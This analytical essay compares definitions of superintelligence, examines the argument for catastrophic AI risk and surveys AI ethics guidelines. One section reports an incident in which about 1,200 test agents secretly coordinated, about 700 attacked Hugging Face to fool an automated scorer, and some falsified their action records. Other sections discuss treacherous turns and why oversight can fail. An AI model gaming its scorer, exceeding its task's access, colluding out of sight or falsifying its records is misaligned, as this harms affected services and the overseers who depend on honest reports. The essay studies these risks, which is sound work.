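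Percentiles avoid the problem of measuring intelligence across species, but they can't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. A system that barely beats the best person at most tasks belongs in the same cell as one that surpasses us as far as we surpass mice. Bostrom's definition would exclude the weaker system because it does not *greatly* exceed human performance. His definition also covers "virtually all domains", which is a stricter requirement than "most tasks".

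The breadth dimension has also drawn criticism. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classifying systems as only narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the two. Choosing the tasks and finding people to compare with is a more practical difficulty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Until better tests exist, two careful assessors could put the same system on different levels.

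### Personal and humanist superintelligence

In 2025 two large companies added adjectives to the word "superintelligence". In July Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a short letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own, to help them pursue their goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with a central system that automates all valuable work while people live on what it produces. The letter describes who would have a superintelligence and what they would use it for, but doesn't define the term. A very good assistant in a pair of glasses might do everything he promises without outperforming a competent human adviser.

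In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, defines humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He prefers systems that focus on particular problems and stay within limits over an unbounded entity with a lot of autonomy. One of his examples is medical superintelligence, which would diagnose illness at an expert level or better.

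Bostrom's usage allows for a "medical superintelligence", as it does for an "engineering superintelligence", but the same system would not qualify without the word "medical". Suleyman's definition of *humanist* superintelligence also requires good behaviour, so it excludes a machine that outperformed everyone at everything but ignored its makers. The definition is reasonable as a statement of what Microsoft hopes to build, but less useful as a classification, because nobody can tell whether a system qualifies until they know whether they can control it.

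### Political texts

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The introduction, rather than the call for a ban, more or less defines the term when it says that leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition, but "all humans" could mean each person individually or humanity working together, which would be much harder to outperform.

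In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the proposed ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. The second condition doesn't require broad ability, so a system that could only design a deadly virus might count as superintelligent. This makes sense for a law about danger, but it differs from every scheme above.

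On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The passages quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* concern "frontier models" and do not define superintelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump explained the choice of term by saying "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

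An executive order that Donald Trump signed the same day does define the term. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which includes spam filters.

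This definition may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), put the deadline in late November 2026. Only Congress can change the statutory definition.

### A company of 10,000 narrow agents

A hypothetical company can show how much these schemes disagree. It has no human employees and 10,000 AI agents. Each agent does one kind of office work, such as checking contracts or designing circuit boards, slightly better than any human specialist and 50 times as fast, but is useless at everything else. Together the agents cover two thirds of all kinds of mental work, and some of them can build a new specialist in about a month. The owners have told the company to make money by any lawful means for the next 20 years, and they do not check individual projects.

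| Scheme | Is it a superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No | It is too slow, and a third of mental work is missing |
| Collective | No | It does not vastly outperform humanity as a whole |
| Quality | No | Its agents are only slightly better than the best people |
| Bostrom's roles | They don't settle it | It would be a sovereign, whatever its level |
| AI services | In part | Its agents provide superhuman services, but its own mandate is open-ended |
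| Patchwork AGI | Perhaps an AGI | It does what no member can do, but the required breadth is unclear |
| AI+ and AI++ | No | It is AI+ at best |
| Levels of AGI | Yes | It beats all humans at most tasks and can acquire new skills |
| Personal | No | It serves its owners' business, not each person's own goals |
| Humanist | No | It has too much autonomy |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Two thirds is not "essentially all" |
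| White House Accord | Unclear | The quoted commitments do not define the word |
| Executive order | Yes | Any AI qualifies, including each agent |
| Proposed ban | Yes | It surpasses people in most fields |

The agents do not seem to qualify as a collective superintelligence. Working 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do the work of about 2.1 million full-time specialists (10,000 × 50 × 4.2). That would be a giant company, but the world has several times as many researchers alone.

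Some of the other verdicts could easily change depending on what we count as one system or one field. The *Levels of AGI* verdict depends on treating the whole company as one system. Someone who graded the agents separately would find 10,000 narrow superhuman systems and no general one. "Two thirds of all kinds of mental work" is also less exact than it sounds. A company without medical agents lacks one field if we count medicine as a single field, but dozens if we count each medical speciality separately.

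Small changes to the company would move it between categories. If the owners approved each project in advance but kept the same agents, the company would be a genie and come closer to Suleyman's ideal. If it built specialists for the missing third, it would come much closer to the Statement's description, though its opponents would still have to argue that "slightly better" counts as "significantly". The proposed law would ban the company as it stands, while a signatory of the Statement could consistently allow it.

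## Which long-term safety concerns depend on the form?

Most long-term concerns about superintelligence come from one argument, that very capable machines could cause a catastrophe. Some steps of the argument apply to any such machine, while others depend on whether the machine is fast, consists of many minds or thinks better than we do, and on how many such machines exist.

### The argument in five premises

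If we separate out the assumptions behind Häggström's capability and motivation claims, there are five premises:

1. People can build a machine that is vastly better than us at the kinds of thinking it would need to take over the world.
2. They can do so before long.
3. Unless its makers take great care, the machine may have goals very different from ours.
4. Almost whatever its goals are, it will have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.
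5. If its plans conflict with ours, it will win.

Anyone who accepts all five should think that building such a machine before solving the alignment problem risks loss of control, and perhaps human extinction.

Häggström supports premise 1 by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search that kept small improvements. He thinks it would be bizarre if that search had happened to find the best possible mind, and engineers can also use the brain as a template. This argument is convincing if thinking is a kind of information processing, but it doesn't show how much better a mind could be. Premise 2 is less certain. The most ambitious forecast of 2020 gave a median date of about 2050 for the decisive breakthrough, but by 2024 many people at the leading AI companies expected it within ten years. Forecasts changed so much in those four years that neither date deserves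 much trust.

Premise 3 relies on the orthogonality thesis, to which Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, for example, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this leads people to overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Häggström partly fills the gap by noting that only a tiny fraction of possible goals put human welfare first, but this matters less because developers don't pick goals at random.

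Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have a better argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains it, prehistoric people who looked for energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but their descendants inherited a taste for sugar and later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Developers likewise reward an AI system for what it does but can't directly set what it wants. A system that had learned to win people's approval might, if it had more power, drug them so that they expressed happiness. Unlike evolution, developers can look for such failures and retrain the system. But they can only test it in situations they can create, and they can't safely test what it would do with control over the world.

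Premise 4 is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps with something else, and Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, if it becomes more intelligent, if it has better technology and if it has more matter and energy for computers. The machine can have these reasons without an instinct for survival, just as, in Bostrom's example, most people have good reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

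Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more and more resources to check that there really were 32, as long as it had no better use for them. The example assumes an agent that always tries to make success more probable. An agent that stopped once it was 99% sure would not behave like this, so premise 4 would be much weaker if designers could reliably build such agents.

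Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 5 by comparing the conflict to chess, where we can be sure that the program Stockfish will beat us without knowing which moves it will make. The comparison is fair about prediction, but a new machine would start in a worse position than Stockfish, which has as many pieces as its opponent and can see the whole board. The machine would start with almost nothing, people would own the power stations, and it could learn some things only through slow experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could begin by paying, persuading or blackmailing people to act for it.

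A review in Lawfare concludes that their case depends on open questions, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. People who accept the argument also disagree widely about its strength. In *The Problem*, MIRI says its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, put the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. If the five premises were the only route to disaster, 90% would require a probability of about 98% for each premise, given the ones before it, while 10% would require about 63%. Neither MIRI nor Häggström calculated their figure this way, but people who all find each premise more likely than not can still assign very different probabilities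 to the conclusion.

### How the premises fare under each form

Speed, numbers and quality do not support the five premises equally.

| Premise | Speed | Collective | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | Stronger: electronics is much faster than neurons | Stronger: programs are easy to copy | Weaker: nobody has met a mind above the human range |
| 2. Soon | Depends on building a human-level mind first | Stronger: large groups of agents already exist | Weaker: progress is hard to measure |
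| 3. Different goals | Weaker if the mind is a copy of a human brain | Mixed: copies share a flaw, but other members may disagree | Stronger: people cannot easily test what it wants |
| 4. Self-protection and resources | Unchanged | Weaker for each member, but not for a shared goal | Stronger: a better mind is likelier to see the reasons |
| 5. Victory | Stronger, except where it has to wait | Stronger if the members cooperate | Strongest |

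The form that most strongly supports premise 5 is therefore also the hardest to show is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes little difference. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they argue that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions might be enough. They note that human groups have often dominated others who had the same kind of brain through fairly small advantages in technology and planning, and they give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. But the conquistadors also had local allies, and the diseases they carried killed many of their opponents, so their victories are poor evidence about how much intelligence alone can do.

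### Less time to notice and correct

Speed mainly reduces the time people have to respond. If a supervisor reviews a system's work every morning, a system running at 10,000 times human speed has about 27 subjective years between reviews. If an alarm goes off and the staff need an hour to decide what to do, the system has almost 14 subjective months in the meantime.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such a speedup is physically possible. They estimate that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand sequential transistor steps to do the work of one neuron firing. They don't offer this as a prediction about fully simulating a neuron.

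A larger staff could partly solve this problem. One person would need 27 years to follow a day of such thinking, but 10,000 readers could do it in a day. Each reader could understand their own part, because a speed superintelligence need not have thoughts that are beyond us. Somebody would still have to put the parts together. A second fast system could also monitor the first, but people would then need an independent reason to trust the second one.

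How a fast mind is built also matters for premise 3. Bostrom notes that an emulation of a human brain might inherit that person's motivations and so have familiar goals. He urges caution because copying or later improvements could corrupt those motivations. Some people have also abused great power, so a fast human mind could be dangerous even if the copy were perfect.

One concern about speed is that technology could advance faster than lawmakers can respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If a law took four years to pass, technology would advance by the equivalent of forty years in the meantime. This problem doesn't depend on the machines' goals and could arise even if they were obedient, so people who reject premise 3 still have a reason to worry about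 speed.

### Many copies and no single culprit

A collective could be dangerous even if none of its members were smarter than a person. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* imagines that another planet has a fast-growing population of skilled humans, comparable in size to Earth's, who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. It concludes that we should worry about an equally large population of AIs without bodies. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that such a population could grow quickly, since producing a human adult takes about 20 years but copying a program takes hardly any time. But every copy needs a computer to run on, so whoever controls the supply of computers can limit the population.

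The number of members matters most when they work together. Human conspiracies often fail because the conspirators want different things or because one of them talks. Copies of one program might have the same goal and no reason to betray each other. They would also share any flaw, although differences in their tasks and some randomness in their output could make them behave differently. By contrast, if one of a bank's thousand human clerks would steal under certain conditions, most of the others probably would not.

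Premise 4 changes here. Bostrom points out that software agents might swap memories and skills so freely that they would be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. The survival of the goal would then matter far more to them than the survival of any particular copy. Switching off a copy that misbehaved might achieve nothing, because the others would continue its work.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose a thousand farms in a dry region each use an agent to buy water as cheaply as possible. Every agent stays within the law and serves its own farm, but together they empty the aquifer. A court could not identify an agent that planned this, and replacing any one agent would not restore the water. People can produce the same result without AI, so the concern does not depend on superintelligence. More capable agents could do it faster, in more markets,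 and before anyone understood the combined effect of their purchases.

### Plans that nobody can check

A quality superintelligence could defeat oversight even if it were slow and worked alone. Enough reviewers could follow the reasoning of an AI that was only faster than they are, but if it reasoned better than they do, adding reviewers might not help at all, just as a thousand novices cannot reliably judge a grandmaster's move by voting on it.

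Sometimes we can check an answer that we could not have found ourselves, such as a mathematical proof or a working machine. But if the system recommended a new constitution or a 30-year plan for a country's economy, no quick test would show whether it was right. We could rely on its record, as most patients do when they choose a surgeon, but a good record is weaker evidence here because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A system whose goals differed from ours would have good reason to hide this while it was weak, and to act on its own goals only when it was strong enough. Bostrom also argues that an agent that cooperates because this serves its final goal will stop as soon as something else serves that goal better.

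A system with excellent goals would also produce plans that people could not follow, so an unreadable plan is not necessarily a trap. Refusing all such plans would mean giving up most of the benefits of having the system, but people could not tell which plans were traps by examining them.

Quality also strengthens premise 4, since Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. A less able system might fail to protect itself because it did not recognise that it had a reason to.

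### One agent, several rivals or many services

The number of agents can matter as much as their form. Bostrom calls a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals a superintelligent singleton. It could decide policy for the whole world, so the outcome would depend on its goals. Most final goals would give it reason to acquire resources without limit, and he expects it would eventually send self-copying spacecraft to collect them from other stars. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, in reply to people who hope that such an agent would still find us useful, for example as trading partners. A disaster caused by a singleton would come from a single mistake about goals, so the natural precaution is to get the first superintelligence right or not build it.

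Premise 4 is less certain if there are several agents of similar power. Bostrom admits that an agent competing with equals may not benefit from expanding, and that nobody fully understands how strategic considerations complicate his examples. Cold Takes raises the related objection that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power might stop any one of them from bringing down civilisation.

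However, people could lose even if the balance held. Bostrom suggests that agents could enforce deals with one another if they could change their own goals and let others verify the change. Machines might then make agreements that people could neither join nor check. Governments could also cause a disaster with machines that shared their goals and obeyed them perfectly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising AI developments could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. It compares the situation to the early nuclear age and proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

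A world of services, as in Drexler's model, weakens premise 4 further. A translation service that finishes its text and stops has little reason to resist being switched off. Its dangers come from its clients and from how services interact. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Better alignment with the user would make this problem worse if the user is a terrorist, but controlling who gets access would help. Services can also cause harm gradually when many lawful tasks interact, as with the farms.

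### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI only seems to work because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first is true of *general* intelligence, the full range of human abilities and more, and the second of *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

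Müller and Cannon then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If it is general in both, a superintelligence can reflect on its goals and give up bad ones, as people sometimes do, so it is hard to see why it would stick to a pointless one. If it is instrumental in both, the machine may not be dangerous. Programs already play Go at a superhuman level, but they don't represent the world beyond the board, where somebody could switch them off. Müller and Cannon compare such a program to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, whereas a general decides which battles matter and may choose to lose one to win the war.

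People who warn about AI seem to imagine a greatly improved Go program that could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but would never conclude that people should keep their promises or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first thought but not the other two.

Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider anything that we can. But intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, so a superintelligence would be less likely than we are to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" just means "leads to more wins". If keeping a promise wins no extra games, the machine's intelligence would lead it to reject the claim that keeping the promise is better.

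Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely change the machine's final goal. The machine can only judge a new goal by its current one. If a machine that wants paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which will usually be the old one. One exception is if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal, and promised it 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

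He concedes that his reply fails if three disputed claims in moral philosophy are all true: that there is an objectively correct morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent who knows it will act on it. He doubts that they are. Even if they are, we might not be safe, because the correct morality might favour replacing us with something that feels more pleasure.

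Müller and Cannon are right that nobody can define a superintelligence as a mind that excels in virtually all domains and then assume that it cannot think about ethics. But their objection does not defeat the argument, because one can state it without the word "intelligence". It then has two premises, that some machine is better than us at gaining power and that this same machine could have goals unlike ours. Häggström's later version, which refers to "capabilities relevant to the ability to take over the world", comes close to this. Müller and Cannon could still reply that such broad abilities would lead a machine to revise its goals, but they would then be making a prediction about machines rather than pointing out a logical error.

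The prediction might be right. Häggström's machine has one clear and fixed goal, and he admits that his defence of this assumption is partly circular. People's goals are not like that. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child and expect to come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not particularly like children beforehand. If machines turn out to have goals as unclear and changeable as ours, reflection could well change those goals, though perhaps not for the better, because Müller and Cannon's evidence of moral progress comes from humans, who already have human feelings when they start to reflect.

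How much the objection matters also depends on the form. It is strongest against a speed superintelligence. By definition, such a system can do all that a human intellect can do, including moral reflection, and it could spend subjective centuries reflecting. The objection is weakest against a large set of narrow agents or services, because each can carry out its own task while nothing may be considering what the whole set is doing. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that purely instrumental AI could do "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly, so a system can be dangerous without meeting Bostrom's definition. Nor is a system hostile just because it meets that definition.

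### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Unintended faults in the test made some of the tasks impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. The main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

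The agents behaved as a collective, reaching milestones together that none of them could have reached alone. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. This is a mild form of the missing culprit problem, because the coordinator mattered a great deal but hundreds of other agents chose to join the attack. METR found that some joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

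The incident gives some support to premise 4, because agents with a narrow, short-term goal looked for information and access far beyond what their task allowed. They did not put their own survival first, since some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the group. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that software agents may care more about a shared goal than about any one copy, although a tendency to cooperate learned from human writing would explain it equally well.

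About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, although they all took the same test and shared a message board. A copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong describes one agent that judged the activity to be malicious and refused to take part. Developers would benefit from knowing why it refused, since a collective of agents like that one would be much safer.

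The incident is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The group's abilities did not vastly exceed those of human organisations, and METR studied those abilities only in connection with hacking. Its members also made a basic mistake. They believed that the scorer would check the records of their work for signs of cheating, and they devoted much of their effort, including the attack, to evading this check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

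The agents were trying to pass a test about breaking into software, as their training would lead one to expect, so the incident also does not show that advanced systems will develop strange goals of their own. We do not know how often similar agents would do anything comparable in an ordinary office job. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that METR examined contained false entries, though only small ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, writes in a 2026 summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A treacherous turn would require a system to deceive people deliberately and wait for the right moment, but these agents targeted the scorer and did not wait.

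The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that the report notes any omissions important to its conclusions. One commenter on LessWrong criticised these terms and called for the kind of access and independence that accident investigators have. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the investigation's scope, so the investigators did not assess whether ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents.

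METR had about 1,300 extremely long agent records to examine. The investigators could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

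## What do AI ethics guidelines ask for, and do they mention superintelligence?

Several research teams have read large numbers of AI ethics guidelines and counted how often each principle appears. They largely agree that the most common principles are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. Superintelligence comes up much less often, but some guidelines do discuss its dangers. A well-known claim that none do is therefore false, and several of the counterexamples are in the sample that the claim describes.

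### Comparisons of guidelines

The best-known comparison of AI ethics guidelines is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich. It covers 84 documents, 88% of which appeared after 2016. Companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34, while none came from an African or South American country acting on its own. The reviewers labelled the values in each document and grouped the labels into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, but no principle appeared in all 84.

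Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, examined a smaller sample of 21 guidelines. He left out most company policies and documents about a single country, and kept those he judged relevant to the international debate. He recorded which issues each guideline discussed. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21, and human oversight in 12. The version published in 2020 has 22 guidelines because he added a fourth report by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI.

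In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) read 200 documents from 37 countries and found 17 principles, including several that Jobin's team had not counted separately, such as labour rights, children's rights and truthfulness. The most common principle varied by type of author: transparency for governments (89.5% of documents), reliability for companies (87.5%), and fairness for campaign groups and other civil society organisations (88.2%).

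Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). According to a summary by Corrêa and colleagues, all 36 covered fairness, 97% covered privacy and accountability, and 69% covered human control of technology.

These studies support one another less than they seem to, because they cover many of the same documents. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) found that 18 of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines were also in the Jobin review. The choice of documents also affects the percentages. Privacy appears in 56% of Jobin's documents, 81% of Hagendorff's and 97% of Fjeld's. This is probably because the Jobin review accepted narrow documents, such as a statement on AI in radiology, while Hagendorff and Fjeld preferred broad ones, which are more likely to mention privacy.

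### The recurring principles

The table shows how many documents each principle appears in. The two studies group the principles differently, so the rows match only roughly. For example, Hagendorff combines sustainability with the common good but counts explainability, which appears in 10 guidelines, separately from transparency.

| Principle | What it requires | Jobin and colleagues (of 84) | Hagendorff (of 21) |
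|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can find out how a system works and when someone is using it | 73 | 15 |
| Justice and fairness | Systems do not discriminate, and people can challenge decisions | 68 | 17 |
| Non-maleficence | Systems are safe and secure, and do no harm | 60 | 15 |
| Responsibility | Somebody answers for what a system does | 60 | 17 |
| Privacy | People control information about themselves | 47 | 17 |
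| Beneficence | AI does good, for its users or for everyone | 41 | 15 |
| Freedom and autonomy | People make their own choices, without manipulation | 34 | 7 |
| Trust | People can rely on AI and on those who make it | 28 | Not counted |
| Sustainability | AI saves energy and protects the environment | 14 | With beneficence |
| Dignity | AI respects human worth and human rights | 13 | Not counted |
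| Solidarity | Society shares the benefits and protects the vulnerable | 6 | 10 |
| Human oversight | People supervise, correct and stop systems | Not a separate principle | 12 |

Human oversight is the principle closest to the safety community's worry about loss of control. The European Union's expert group put it first among its seven requirements, but 9 of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed do not discuss it. Jobin's team treats oversight as a way to achieve other principles, such as transparency and avoiding harm.

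### The same word can mean different things

Jobin and colleagues warn that guidelines name the same principles but interpret them differently. Some authors who call for transparency want developers to publish source code, while others want them to explain how they use data or what a system cannot do. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. A bank could meet one standard of transparency by telling customers that a program had scored their loan applications, but fail another by refusing to let an outside auditor inspect the program.

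Authors seldom define responsibility. Some assign it to developers, others to designers, institutions or the whole industry, and they disagree about whether an AI system could be accountable. Corrêa and colleagues found a similar problem with "human-centred" AI. One guideline says that technology should benefit "the people", while an IBM guide tells designers to keep the norms and values of "your user group" in mind. A program for choosing tenants that followed IBM's rule might suit its users, the landlords, and treat tenants badly.

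Principles can also conflict. A developer who wants to make a system less biased may need more data about more people, but those people may use their privacy rights to withhold it. Most guidelines do not explain which principle should take priority.

This vagueness matters most for superintelligence when guidelines discuss safety. The Jobin review found that "harm" in the guidelines mostly means discrimination, violations of privacy or physical injury, and less often harms such as lost skills or damage to infrastructure. The review has no category for AGI or existential risk, so readers cannot tell from its count of 60 whether the guidelines' writers wanted secure databases or AI that would not stop people from switching it off. "Alignment" is ambiguous too. Corrêa's team groups it with human-centredness in a category they describe as a "catch-all", which often means only a collection of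 things that people value, such as freedom and privacy.

### Hagendorff's claim about AGI

The claim that guidelines ignore superintelligence comes from Hagendorff's section on omissions. He wrote in the preprint that no guideline discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats", and called this the most striking omission because other writers had discussed the topic thoroughly.

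In the published version, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), he is more forgiving. He argues that guidelines have no good reason to omit topics such as the social and environmental harms of AI, but can justify omitting AGI and machine consciousness because these technologies are "purely speculative". He adds that a significant part of the AI community considers AGI and its dangers likely, so guidelines could discuss whether to prohibit some research. The *Statement on Superintelligence* made a similar proposal five years later.

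The published version softens the criticism but makes a broader factual claim. The preprint says that guidelines do not discuss the *dangers* of AGI, while the published version says that they do not discuss AGI. A guideline that welcomed AGI without mentioning any risks would contradict only the later claim.

He normally recorded an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly for at least a paragraph, but he made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. So a sentence can count in a one-page list of principles but not in a 100-page report.

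### What the documents in his sample say

The Asilomar principles are the clearest counterexample. They came from a January 2017 conference in California, and Hagendorff's table lists them at 646 words, so his exception for short documents applies. The last five of the 23 principles are about longer-term issues. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, number 21 calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the risks AI systems pose, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". Number 22 calls for strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves. Number 23 mentions superintelligence by name and says it should be developed only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals".

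OpenAI's 2018 Charter is mainly about AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In it, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also worries that the final stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. Hagendorff's table lists the 441-word Charter as several short principles for the ethical use of AI, which misses its focus on AGI.

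The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 encourage continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), published by the engineers' association IEEE, has a chapter on the safety and beneficence of AGI and artificial superintelligence. The finished edition of 2019 has no such chapter, although it is more than twice as long.

Hagendorff also included the Obama administration's 2016 report on the future of AI. The report does discuss superintelligent machines, but mainly to conclude that long-term worries about them should have little influence on current policy.

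Hagendorff's claim is therefore wrong in both forms. It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that most of the guidelines in his sample contain little or nothing about superintelligence, and that the short ones that mention it give developers almost no practical help. For example, a developer who agreed with Asilomar principle 22 would still need to find out what "strict safety and control measures" are. But many guidelines give developers just as little practical help with fairness.

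### The European and UNESCO texts

The European Union's expert group published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018 and the final text in April 2019. The draft discusses potential longer-term concerns, including artificial consciousness and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group described these scenarios as speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but noted that the harm could be very great. It said its members had not agreed on the list of critical concerns that included this passage, and it asked the public for comments.

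In the final text, the group still recommends regular assessments of long-term concerns, but it moves the examples to a footnote and adds that many people consider them unrealistic. Hagendorff's table dates the European guidelines to 2018, so he probably used the draft, in which AGI appears in the main text.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The closest passages are a remark that AI could in the long term challenge people's sense of their own agency, and a rule that people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The rule would also apply to a superintelligence, but UNESCO probably had hospitals and weapons in mind.

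### How many guidelines mention it?

Corrêa and colleagues come closest to an answer, because they classified all 200 documents by the problems that motivated them. They called a document short-term if it focused on problems with current systems, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and long-term if it focused on possible future systems, such as superintelligent AI or AGI with the wrong goals. A third category covered documents concerned with both.

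The paper classed 47% of its 200 documents as short-term, 52% as mixed and 2% as long-term. Its discussion section gives the last figure as 1.5%, or three documents, and describes the attention to long-term effects as "seemingly low".

The 1.5% figure is misleading on its own because it leaves out documents like the Asilomar principles, which cover privacy as well as existential risk and so belong in the mixed category by these definitions. But the 52% would be far too high as an estimate of how many guidelines mention superintelligence, because the mixed category also includes documents about autonomous weapons, lost jobs, the environment and the need to update schools. The data therefore show only that between three and about 107 of the 200 documents discuss dangers from much more capable systems.

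One person made the final classification of all 200 documents, which makes the coding more consistent. But the line between short-term and mixed problems is not sharp, and a second reader might have drawn it elsewhere.

Gornet and colleagues counted words in 436 documents, which they selected from an initial 730 because they were accessible, in English, about AI ethics, and meant to tell people what they should do. About 7% of the 436 contain "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence", and 48% contain their keywords for fairness. Most of the documents that mention AGI also mention fairness, so it seems that few authors treated the two topics as alternatives.

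A keyword search counts guidelines that mention AGI only to exclude it from their scope, and it misses guidelines that use synonyms. The Asilomar principles, for example, use "superintelligence" and "advanced AI" but never "AGI". The true share of documents that mention very capable AI is probably higher than 7%, though nothing suggests that it is close to half.

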